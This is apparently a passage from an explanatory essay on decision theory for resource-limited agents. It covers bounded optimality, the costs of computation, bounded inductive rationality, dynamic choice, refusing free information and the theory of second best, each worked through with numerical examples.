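Running the quick rule first delays the slow one by a second but nearly always leaves the machine with some answer. Russell and Subramanian give an efficient method for finding the best sequence for any set of rules and distribution of arrival times, and prove that this sequence is bounded-optimal among programs of this simple kind. In a simulation with 40 neural networks that took between 1 and 40 seconds, the best sequence outperformed the best single network by about 7 per cent when letters arrived every ten seconds on average. The sequence needed no extra hardware, and its advantage grew as arrivals became more irregular.

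The rules do not have to be perfect. If a learning procedure finds rules whose quality is within 0.01 of the best possible and estimates their quality to within 0.005, the resulting program is at most 0.02 worse than the best one.

Russell and Subramanian acknowledge that the strict standard may be too demanding to permit many general results. A slightly faster machine or a slightly different deadline may change which program is best, and finding the best one becomes difficult once the programs are more complicated than a list of rules. They therefore propose a weaker standard, modelled on how computer scientists compare algorithms. A sorting method counts as efficient if its running time grows slowly enough with the length of the list, even if another method is twice as fast. Similarly, a program is asymptotically bounded-optimal if, for some constant k, its worst-case performance on a machine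 k times faster is at least as good as that of any program on the original machine in all sufficiently complex environments.

This allows one program to work for all deadlines. The program runs the best procedure for a deadline of one second, then the best for two seconds, then four, eight and so on, and keeps the best answer so far. Suppose another procedure needs t seconds to reach its answer on the original machine. The first deadline in the series that is at least t seconds is less than 2t, and running the series up to and including that deadline takes less than 4t. On a machine four times faster, the program therefore has an answer at least as good before the other procedure finishes.

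The usefulness of this weaker standard depends on k. Making a machine four times faster is often practical, but AIXItl also matches the best short programs up to a constant factor, and that factor is large enough to make it useless. Russell and Subramanian therefore say they would be happy with such a program unless k were enormous. Building the all-deadlines program also requires already having a good procedure for each fixed deadline.

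Bounded optimality also requires a designer to specify which environments matter and how likely they are, whereas AIXI uses a universal prior. But a proof that a program is bounded-optimal describes what a real machine will do. Russell and Subramanian believed, but had not proved, that simple ideal designs might be poor starting points for finding bounded-optimal programs. If so, simplifying AIXI to fit a small machine may be the wrong way to build an agent for it.

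### A price for each bit of thought

In *A Unified Framework for Resource-Bounded Autonomous Agents Interacting with Unknown Environments*, Ortega (2010) began with AIXI but grew pessimistic about scaling it down. Attempts to approximate it had worked only in narrow domains or on toy problems, while ants and bees navigate complex terrain with very small brains.

Ortega proposes including the cost of choosing in what the agent maximises. Let P₀(x) be the probability that the agent would choose option x without thinking, P(x) the probability after thinking, and U(x) the utility of x. The agent maximises

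Σ P(x) · U(x) − α · Σ P(x) · log₂[P(x)/P₀(x)]

The first sum is the expected utility. The second is the relative entropy between the new probabilities and the old ones, which measures in bits how far thinking has changed the agent's behaviour, and α is the price of a bit. The best choice is to make P(x) proportional to

P₀(x) · 2^(U(x)/α)

Suppose one option is worth 0.6 and another 0.5, and without thinking the agent would pick either with equal probability.

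| Price per bit, α | Chance of choosing the better option | Expected utility before costs | Bits used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.9% | 0.600 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 67% | 0.567 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 52% | 0.552 | 0.001 |

As the penalty per bit approaches zero, the agent becomes certain to take the best option, as in ordinary decision theory. As the penalty grows without limit, the agent keeps its original behaviour. In between, it makes mistakes, but mistakes that lose more utility are rarer. At a penalty of 0.1 per bit, the agent's expected utility after the penalty is 0.559. Making certain of the better option would use a whole bit and leave 0.5, less than the 0.55 it could expect without thinking.

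A computer uses time and memory, and Ortega concedes that nobody understands how these relate in general to bits of relative entropy, and that the question touches on open problems in complexity theory. But he offers an example in which relative entropy tracks the amount of computation. Someone has to pick a large number from a shuffled list of the numbers 1 to 10, and can inspect as many as they like before taking the largest seen. Inspecting one gives 5.5 on average, inspecting five gives 9.2, and inspecting all ten gives 10. The relative entropy rises almost exactly in proportion to the number of comparisons, at a little under 0.4 bits for each. If each bit subtracts 2 from the value of the number chosen, it is best to inspect three numbers. If each bit subtracts 1, it is best to inspect five, and if each subtracts less than about 0.21, it is best to inspect all ten.

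This is a partial answer, because the effort needed per bit changes with the size of the problem. Finding the largest of 10 numbers takes 9 comparisons and yields 3.3 bits, or 2.7 comparisons per bit. Finding the largest of 1,000 takes 999 comparisons and yields 10 bits, or 100 comparisons per bit. Applying the first rate to the larger search would greatly underestimate the effort it takes. The formula describes well how an agent should trade accuracy against effort within one kind of problem, but someone has to set a new rate for each kind.

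Other theories take different resources into account. *Resource Rationality* (Icard, 2023) describes a broader programme that combines decision theory with the theory of computation. Thinking takes time and energy, so part of being rational is knowing when to skip it. A commuter who takes the bus out of habit might save a minute of travel by comparing routes each morning, but if the comparison takes five minutes, the habit is the better policy.

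The best way for a limited agent to act depends on what counts as success for it and what limits its abilities. Researchers also use this idea to develop hypotheses about how people think. They work out what a system with certain limits should do, for example when moving its eyes across a page, and then check whether people do it.

A theorist who can choose both the agent's goal and its limits may be able to make almost any behaviour look rational. Icard accepts that the verdicts depend on how the theorist describes the agent's situation, but replies that the approach's breadth makes up for this. That reply is fair for engineers, who usually know their machine's limits. For explaining human behaviour, it is convincing only with independent evidence of the limits, such as how long people actually take to compare bus routes.

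### Acting without knowing all of mathematics

Suppose an agent can either take a certain 0.6 or accept a bet that pays 1 if the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π is 1 and nothing if it is 0. Ordinary decision theory assumes logical omniscience, meaning that the agent knows every mathematical consequence of what it believes. Under that theory, the agent should simply calculate the digit and bet if it is 1, but probably no real agent can do this. If there is no practical way to predict such digits better than chance, taking the 0.6 seems clearly right. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) look for a theory that explains why.

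Giving "the digit is 1" a probability of 1/2 breaks the rules of probability, even though it seems natural. As *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out, those rules require equal probabilities for logically equivalent statements, and finding out which statements are equivalent takes computation. "The digit is 1" is equivalent to either "2 + 2 = 4" or "2 + 2 = 5", so the rules require its probability to be 1 or 0, even before the agent has computed the digit.

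Oesterheld and colleagues consider an agent that faces an endless series of decisions. Each time, it chooses an option and estimates the reward it will get. It also considers a list of hypotheses, such as all those that a computer can evaluate within some time limit. A hypothesis here is a rule that recommends an option in each round and attaches a predicted reward, which Oesterheld and colleagues call a promise. The agent is rational in their sense if it meets two conditions:

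- In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it receives.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent tests it infinitely often by following its recommendation. The rewards in these tests must fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

The second condition prevents the agent from ignoring an attractive hypothesis without good evidence against it, and the first prevents the agent from satisfying the second by always estimating a reward of 1.

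In the version with repeated bets, the agent chooses in round t between a sum xₜ, which it knows in advance, and a bet on digit number 2ᵗ of π. One hypothesis always recommends taking xₜ and promises exactly xₜ. Because the agent always receives xₜ when it follows this recommendation, it can reject the hypothesis only finitely often, and must eventually estimate at least xₜ. Another hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises 0.49. If the digits look random to the agent, the bet pays 0.5 on average in the tests, so the agent can't keep rejecting this hypothesis either. The same is true of hypotheses that promise 0.499, 0.4999 and so on.

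The agent's estimates must therefore approach at least the larger of 1/2 and xₜ, and by the first condition its average reward must match them. To earn that much, it must bet in nearly every round where xₜ is below 1/2 and take xₜ in nearly every round where it is above. If xₜ alternates between 0.4 and 0.6, the agent learns to earn 0.55 per round. It learns to take 0.6 over a bet on a remote digit without ever assigning the digit a probability. A hypothesis that recommends the bet and promises 0.9 loses about 0.4 in credibility per test, so the agent can keep rejecting it but must test it again from time to time.

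The argument assumes that no quick calculation predicts the digits better than chance. If one did, some hypothesis on the list would use it, and the agent would learn to follow that hypothesis.

### An auction among hypotheses

Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent. In every round, the agent holds an auction in which each hypothesis bids the reward it predicts, up to the amount in its account. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the winning bid as its estimate of the reward. It then subtracts the bid from the winner's account and adds the reward actually received. A hypothesis that overestimates the reward therefore runs out of money. Every account also receives a small allowance each round, so even a hypothesis with little money can eventually afford another test.

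The agent must have slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers. If it had only as much as they do, a hypothesis could calculate what the agent was about to do, recommend something else and promise a reward of 1, and the agent would never test it. Like AIXI, the agent is therefore not among its own hypotheses. This matters less than it does for AIXI, because the hypotheses only have to recommend options that deliver the rewards they promise and don't have to describe the world correctly.

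The theory also covers options whose payoffs depend on what the agent will choose. Suppose one option always pays 1/2, and the other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first and 0 if it chooses the second. A logically omniscient agent that always picks the best option would know its own choice, and would then prefer the other option. The inductive agent learns that the second option pays 0 whenever it is chosen, and that the first always pays the 1/2 predicted by the hypothesis recommending it. It never has to determine what the second option would have paid when it chose the first.

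In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two such agents can learn to cooperate, even though each cares only about the current round. The theorem shows that for any pattern of play that gives both players more than they could guarantee for themselves, some pairs of these agents settle close to that pattern. It doesn't show that a typical pair will cooperate.

The theory draws heavily on logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues developed to assign probabilities to mathematical statements with limited computing power. They treat the probabilities as market prices and require that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits at limited risk. Oesterheld and colleagues also judge an agent against every efficiently computable competitor, but their competitors recommend actions instead of trading on statements.

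An agent that maximises expected reward using probabilities from logical induction needs probabilities for what would happen if it took actions it will not take, and experience never tests those. Choosing at random now and then would solve this problem. Oesterheld and colleagues object to making randomness a requirement of rationality, since an agent may face situations where it has no private source of randomness. They think logical induction with random choices could probably be used to construct agents that meet their own criterion.

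They also compare their theory with bounded optimality, which seeks the best program for a given machine. Finding that program is generally hard, and the task moves the difficulty from the agent to its designer, who may run into the same paradoxes of self-reference. The auction is a general method, but it guarantees sensible behaviour only in the limit.

The wait can be extremely long. In one allowance scheme that Oesterheld and colleagues suggest, hypothesis number i receives 1/(n · i²) in round n. Suppose hypothesis 1 recommends an option that always gives a reward of 0.5 and promises exactly that, while hypothesis 10 recommends one that always gives a reward of 1. Hypothesis 10 can't win an auction until it has more than 0.5 in its account, which takes about 3 × 10²¹ rounds. An allowance of 1/(√n · i²) also meets the theory's requirements and cuts the wait to about 660 rounds. But larger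 allowances let hypotheses overestimate rewards by more. After 1,000 rounds, the limit on the agent's average overestimate is about 0.1 under this scheme, compared with 0.01 under the first.

Oesterheld and colleagues reply that nobody should expect more, because no theory could determine how best to spend ten hours of computing on an arbitrary problem, or at what odds to bet on a particular mathematical conjecture. This explains why the guarantee concerns learning, but a designer would still want to know how long the learning takes. *ARCHES* finds the same gap in logical induction, which doesn't usefully estimate how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task or set an upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do.

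The agent is also short-sighted by design, since it learns to maximise only the reward from its current decision. If it made a new decision each morning, it would learn not to buy a monthly bus pass, because a single ticket is cheaper that day. If its designers made each decision a plan for a whole month, it could learn to buy the pass, but it would still ignore how this month's plan affects the next.

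## Should an agent that will make mistakes later copy the ideal now?

AIXI's formula values each action as if the agent will choose all its later actions perfectly. An agent that will make mistakes later gets less than that value, so the action AIXI would take now may not be the best one for it.

In the earlier choice between a safe action that pays 0.6 and a risky one that is equally likely to always pay 1 or always pay 0, AIXI tries the risky action first if it has two cycles left. Suppose an agent correctly repeats the risky action if it pays 1, but wrongly repeats it with probability q if it pays 0, perhaps because it feels a win is due.

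risky first: ½ × (1 + 1) + ½ × (0 + (1 − q) × 0.6) = 1.3 − 0.3q

safe first: 1.2, as before

If q is above 1/3, the agent should play safe, even though it has the same beliefs about the two actions and wants the same rewards as AIXI. Self-AIXI could make the same choice because it underestimated itself, but this agent's low estimate of its future performance is accurate.

The trial can be worthwhile at a higher error rate when more cycles remain. Suppose the agent repeats the failed action with probability q in every remaining cycle. With ten cycles left, the trial is still worthwhile if q is below about 0.63. If q is above 2/3, the trial is not worthwhile however many cycles remain.

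To calculate the right value, the agent has to replace each later maximum in AIXI's formula with an average over the actions it will probably take. If the tree of possible decisions is too large for this, the agent can cut the tree short and use its own estimate of the value of what follows each branch, as in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations* (2026). These estimates can account for the agent's own mistakes.

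### Naive, sophisticated and resolute agents

An agent may also abandon a good plan because its preferences change. *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1955) describes a consumer with a fixed stock of goods to use up over a lifetime. Consumers who give extra weight to the present may resolve to start saving next month, then put it off again when next month comes. Strotz calls those who never notice this pattern spendthrifts. Those who do notice can bind their future selves or choose the best plan among those they will actually follow.

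Later writers, including the economist Peter Hammond, call an agent naive if it picks the plan that now looks best without asking whether it will follow through. A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices and picks the best action given those predictions. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended a third kind, the resolute agent, which adopts a good plan and sticks to it even when it would otherwise prefer something else.

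*Oughts, options, and actualism* (Jackson and Pargetter, 1986) discusses the best-known example, Professor Procrastinate. An editor asks the professor, who is the best person for the job, to review a book. If the professor accepts, he will keep putting the review off and never write it. If he declines, someone less qualified will write it. Suppose a review by the professor is worth 10, a review by someone else is worth 6, and no review is worth 0.

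| Kind of agent | What the professor does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Accepts, intending to write, and never does | 0 |
| Sophisticated | Declines | 6 |
| Sophisticated, with a way to bind himself that costs 1 | Accepts, and writes to avoid a penalty | 9 |
| Resolute | Accepts, and writes because he planned to | 10 |

One argument for naive choice is that an agent has no reason to follow a plan merely because it once looked best, and Strotz agrees that doing so would be irrational. Naive choice also needs no self-prediction, and it works perfectly for an agent whose preferences stay consistent and who makes no mistakes. Other agents can take a series of steps that each look reasonable and reach an outcome they never wanted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives the example of Alex, who prefers computer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a dollar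 for each improvement. Alex starts with C, swaps it for B, then A, then C again, and ends up with the same computer and three dollars less.

The best argument for sophisticated agents' approach is that they compare only outcomes they expect to happen. They may also pay to restrict their own future choices. Strotz had his university spread his salary over twelve months instead of nine, even though he lost interest he could have used. He thought people would do this more often if they were surer of their future tastes and opportunities, since they also pay to keep options open. The main drawback of sophistication is that the professor settles for 6 when he could get 10. Some versions of Alex's trades also work even against an agent who foresees them all.

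Binding oneself also raises the question of whose preferences should count. Strotz writes that "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals", and compares them to brothers who take turns controlling a family estate. A brother who ties up the money in a trust enforces his own preferences, but the brothers who follow him may reasonably object.

McClennen and the philosopher David Gauthier argue that rationality should mean following the best procedure for making decisions, even if it sometimes requires an action that looks pointless when the time comes. Their hardest case is Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that will make you ill for a day. The money arrives in the morning, and you keep it whether or not you drink. If you know that you will reconsider in the afternoon,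 you can hardly form the intention tonight, but a resolute agent can form it and so gets the million.

But the resolute agent then has to drink the toxin for no further benefit, which many philosophers think cannot be rational. Michael Bratman's more moderate view is that people should generally keep to a plan if they would later regret dropping it. In an example from Warren Quinn, someone is offered $10,000 for each of a thousand imperceptible increases in an electric current, but would end up in agony if they accepted them all. Bratman's planner chooses a stopping point and keeps to it. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman reply that the person needs no plan, as long as they stop in good time.

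Resolve helps an agent resist temptation, but it helps less if the agent simply makes errors. The agent that wrongly repeats the risky action may have firmly intended to switch. A device that makes the second choice for it would help more, because it would reduce q to zero.

### What one could do and what one will do

Philosophers called actualists hold that the professor ought to decline, because he would not write the review if he accepted, while possibilists hold that he ought to accept, because the best thing he can do is accept and write it. PhilPapers' *Actualism and possibilism in ethics* makes explicit that the dispute concerns cases in which the person could do the job well. If illness would prevent the professor from writing, possibilists would also say he ought to decline.

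An advantage of possibilism is that it doesn't let people use their faults as an excuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) describes someone who could go to an ex-partner's wedding and be pleasant, but who would freely choose to get drunk and ruin it. If this person has no duty to attend, their disposition to behave badly exempts them from a duty that better-behaved guests have. The drawback is that under possibilism this person should attend and be pleasant, and if they do only the first, they ruin the wedding.

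Actualism avoids that outcome, but it seems to give the professor conflicting duties. He ought to accept and write, since he has no better option, and he also ought to decline. Jackson and Pargetter insist that an ethical theory must leave people able to do everything they ought to do. Actualism can meet this requirement, because if the professor did accept and write, accepting would have led to a review and so would have been right.

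Possibilists can also agree that a friend should advise the professor to decline, and still deny that this settles what he ought to do. That seems fair as a point about blame, since the professor is at fault for not writing, but it doesn't help much with the decision.

*Probabilism* bases a third answer on the idea that the future is open, so there may be no fact about what the professor would do, only a probability. If he would write with probability p, accepting is worth 10p and declining is worth 6, so he should accept if p is above 0.6. The calculation with q has the same form. This seems the most useful of the three answers for an agent choosing its next action, although it requires the professor to treat his own free choice partly as something to forecast.

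### When to refuse free information

In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. Neth (2023), in *Non-Ideal Decision Theory*, illustrates this with a race between two horses. One horse wins three times out of four in rain, and the other wins three times out of four in sunshine. A bet on either horse wins $1 or loses $2. Without a forecast, each horse has an even chance, so the best choice is not to bet. Someone who hears an accurate forecast can back the horse that the weather favors, with an expected gain of ¾ × 1 − ¼ × 2 = $0.25.

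In general, let E stand for each piece of evidence the agent might receive. Then

Σ P(E) · max(a) [expected utility of a, given E] ≥ max(a) [expected utility of a]

where max(a) picks the best available action. For every E, the action that looked best beforehand is still available, so the best action given E is at least as good. Averaging over E preserves the inequality.

The proof assumes that the information costs nothing, leaves the options and their utilities unchanged, and tells the agent which one of a list of mutually exclusive possibilities is true. It also assumes that the agent's actions do not affect the facts it is uncertain about, and that the agent has precise probabilities, maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update by Bayes' rule. Neth focuses on the last assumption. Even an agent that always updates correctly can reasonably doubt that it will, because it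 knows about strokes, common fallacies and its own past errors.

In an example adapted from Neth, Ann is going to bet on the second of two tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. She can see the first toss before she bets. If it lands heads, the correct probability of heads on the second toss is 2/3, and the same goes for tails. A modest bet wins or loses $1, so a modest bet on the side that came up first has an expected gain of $0.33. A reckless bet wins $2 or loses $10, for an expected loss of $2. Ann thinks that, with probability ε, she will overreact to the first toss, become 95 per cent sure of a repeat and make the reckless bet. (Neth's figure is 90 per cent, but at that level the two bets would look equally good to her.)

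value of looking first: (1 − ε) × 1/3 − ε × 2

If she doesn't look, the best she can do is zero, so she should refuse to look if ε is above 1/7, even though the information is free, true and relevant.

Neth proves that for any agent with even a slight doubt about its updating, there is some decision before which it should refuse free information. The proof assumes that the agent's errors carry no hidden information about the truth and that outcomes of every intermediate value are possible. Refusing information is still not a good general policy, since Ann gains about $0.22 on average by looking when ε is 5 per cent. A small doubt justifies refusing only when an overreaction would lose far more than a correct response would gain. A familiar example of refusing information is marking essays without seeing the students' names, because a teacher who knows that a student got an A last time may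 give that fact too much weight.

### Losing money for certain

Earlier, a commuter with inconsistent odds accepted two bets on the bus that together were certain to lose $1. The philosopher David Lewis used a similar argument, with bets made at different times, to show that anyone who plans to update by a rule other than Bayes' will accept a series of bets that is certain to lose. Neth shows that someone who merely suspects they might break Bayes' rule can also be led to accept a certain loss.

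In Neth's example, Beatrice is about to see two tosses of a fair coin. She thinks that if the first lands heads, there is a 10 per cent chance that she will wrongly become 90 per cent sure that the second will land tails. She would then accept 10 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the second lands heads, though the bet is worth 50 cents. Suppose she has paid 47.5 cents for a bet that pays 50 cents unless she makes this error. For another 4.5 cents, she can buy two bets that pay out only if she makes it. All three bets are fairly priced by her present probabilities. The table gives her gains and losses in cents.

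| What happens | Without the two extra bets | With them |
|---|---|---|
| No error | +2.5 | −2 |
| Error, then tails | −37.5 | −2 |
| Error, then heads | −137.5 | −2 |

With the extra bets Beatrice is certain to lose 2 cents, but without them she loses the same amount on average and risks losing much more. Neth compares this to insuring a house against fire, which also replaces the risk of a large loss with a certain small one. Critics can reply that she would lose nothing if she never bought or sold bets, but she cannot guarantee now that she won't sell cheaply later. The certain loss may therefore be due to a fault in her future self, and it is a poor reason to call her present choice irrational.

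### Advice for someone with inconsistent preferences

Neth also considers agents like Alex, whose preferences run in a circle. The theorems that derive probabilities from preferences, including those of Savage and of Sunehag and Hutter, apply only to agents who satisfy all the axioms. They give Alex no probabilities, so an adviser could not work out which of Alex's options has the highest expected utility.

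Neth solves this by using only preferences between simple bets. Suppose Alex considers 100 lottery tickets equally likely to win. If Alex would rather bet on rain than on any 30 of the tickets, but would rather bet on any 31 tickets than on rain, then Alex's probability of rain is between 30 and 31 per cent. A lottery with more tickets gives a narrower range. The method works however confused Alex's preferences about computers are, as long as Alex's preferences about these bets are orderly.

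An adviser can then correct some mistakes. Consider two lotteries with 100 tickets each:

| Tickets | First lottery | Second lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | $12 | $12 |
| 6–10 | $14 | $12 |
| 11–15 | $96 | $90 |
| 16–100 | $96 | $96 |

The first lottery is at least as good as the second on every ticket. Yet most people chose the second when Birnbaum and Navarrete described the lotteries by their percentages, in a 1998 study that Neth cites. A theory that requires sensible preferences between lotteries before it can assign probabilities would not apply to these people. The drawback of Neth's method is that it assumes the agent can compare ever finer lotteries without limit, and Neth accepts that the method relies mostly on this assumption.

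### When a partial improvement makes things worse

In *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956), the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that if an economy cannot meet one of the conditions for the best outcome, meeting the others is generally no longer best.

Suppose each unit of a product costs $2 to make and causes $4 of pollution damage. Customers will buy Q units at a price of 10 − Q dollars. A monopolist maximises profit by selling 4 units at $6. The product's total value to customers, minus production costs and pollution damage, is then $8. Competition would push the price down to $2 and sales up to 8 units. The total would then fall to zero, even though competition is part of the economists' ideal, because the monopolist's high price was making up for the missing tax on pollution. With a tax of $4 a unit, a competitive market would also sell 4 units, so competition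 would do no harm.

The same thing can happen within one agent. Suppose an agent would always repeat the risky action after a failure (q = 1), but avoids failure by playing safe. It differs from AIXI in both its first move and its response to failure, and it earns 1.2. If it corrected only its first move, it would earn 1.0. An optimist that plans only one step ahead would also do worse if it adopted AIXI's rule of maximising expected reward without planning further ahead, because it would never try the risky action.

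Partial improvements can do harm when the value of one correction depends on another that is missing, but Lipsey and Lancaster's result does not imply that they usually do. If an agent's decisions are independent of one another, getting one more right always helps. A designer bringing an agent closer to an ideal therefore needs to know which of the agent's faults compensate for others.

### Measuring the distance to the ideal

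The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* describes a common defence of unattainable ideals, which is that people should come as close to them as they can. Nobody can check that all their beliefs are consistent, because even 140 independent beliefs have about 1.4 × 10⁴² combinations of truth and falsehood. On this view, someone who checks more combinations is still a better reasoner than someone who checks fewer.

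The philosopher Julia Staffel made this idea more exact in *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019) and in work with Glauber De Bona. They measure how far a person's probabilities are from the nearest consistent ones, and show that reducing this distance in the right way brings more of the benefits of consistency. The table uses the example of the commuter who gives the bus a 60 per cent chance of being on time and a 60 per cent chance of being late. It shows the certain loss from buying a $1 bet on each outcome at these odds, and the squared error summed over both probabilities.

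| On time / late | Certain loss | Error if on time | Error if late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 60% | $0.20 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 55% / 55% | $0.10 | 0.505 | 0.505 |
| 50% / 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 90% / 10% | 0 | 0.02 | 1.62 |

Moving straight towards 50/50 helps at every step, whether or not the bus is late. Jumping to 90/10 also makes the probabilities consistent, but it triples the error if the bus is late. Both the direction of the change and the remaining distance matter.

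This does answer the worry about second best, but only for probabilities and only for changes in the right direction. An agent with better probabilities may not always act better, because a flaw in how it chooses may interact with them. Neth adds that agents cannot always move closer to the ideal. Ann may have no way to make herself less likely to overreact before the coin lands, and she still has to decide whether to look.

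### Recipe, yardstick and limit

People use ideals in at least three ways, and an ideal can be good for one and bad for another.

Using an ideal as a recipe means copying either its method or its actions. Copying the method of maximising expected utility would mean listing every option and calculating its value. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that the theory doesn't require this, because it specifies only which act to choose, given the agent's beliefs and desires, and not how to find it. Habits and plans often lead to the same act with much less effort, and a musician who stopped to evaluate every possible next note would ruin the performance.

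Copying the ideal's actions can be just as unwise. In chess, either one side can force a win or both can force a draw. If White can force a win and both players are perfect, Black might as well resign before the first move. But a human with Black should play on, because a human opponent will probably make mistakes.

An ideal can be used to measure how much an agent loses, even if the agent shouldn't imitate it. In the two-cycle problem with q at 0.5, AIXI tries the risky action first and gets 1.3. For an agent that will make mistakes later, trying the risky action is worth 1.15 and playing safe is worth 1.2, so the agent loses 0.15 by copying AIXI's first move and 0.1 by playing safe. Someone who measures the agent against AIXI should therefore advise against copying that move here.

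Comparing an agent with an ideal doesn't show how much of its loss was avoidable. Suppose someone offers you £100 to name the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. An ideal agent would say 181 and 457 and take the money. Nearly everyone would fall £100 short of that agent, but this is hardly a criticism of how they spent the ten seconds. Icard wants a theory of rationality to identify possibilities for improvement, which requires comparing people with the best they could do given their limits. Bounded optimality does this for programs, comparing each with the best program that could run on the same machine.

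An ideal can serve as a limit that agents should approach as their time, memory and reliability grow. This use needs an argument that the loss shrinks to zero, which may fail if an agent's tasks grow with its abilities. For example, an agent with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal error in each cycle has a 99 per cent chance of surviving 10 cycles but only a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000. To get closer to the ideal over longer lives, it has to reduce its error rate faster than its horizon grows.

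Even where the limit is right, progress towards it can go a long way without increasing the agent's reward. In the two-cycle problem, an agent that chooses its first move well has an expected reward of 1.2 whether q is 0.9 or 0.4. Its expected reward rises only once q falls below 1/3 and the risky action becomes worth trying. Someone who judged the agent by its rewards alone might give up on improving its reliability just before the improvement began to raise them.
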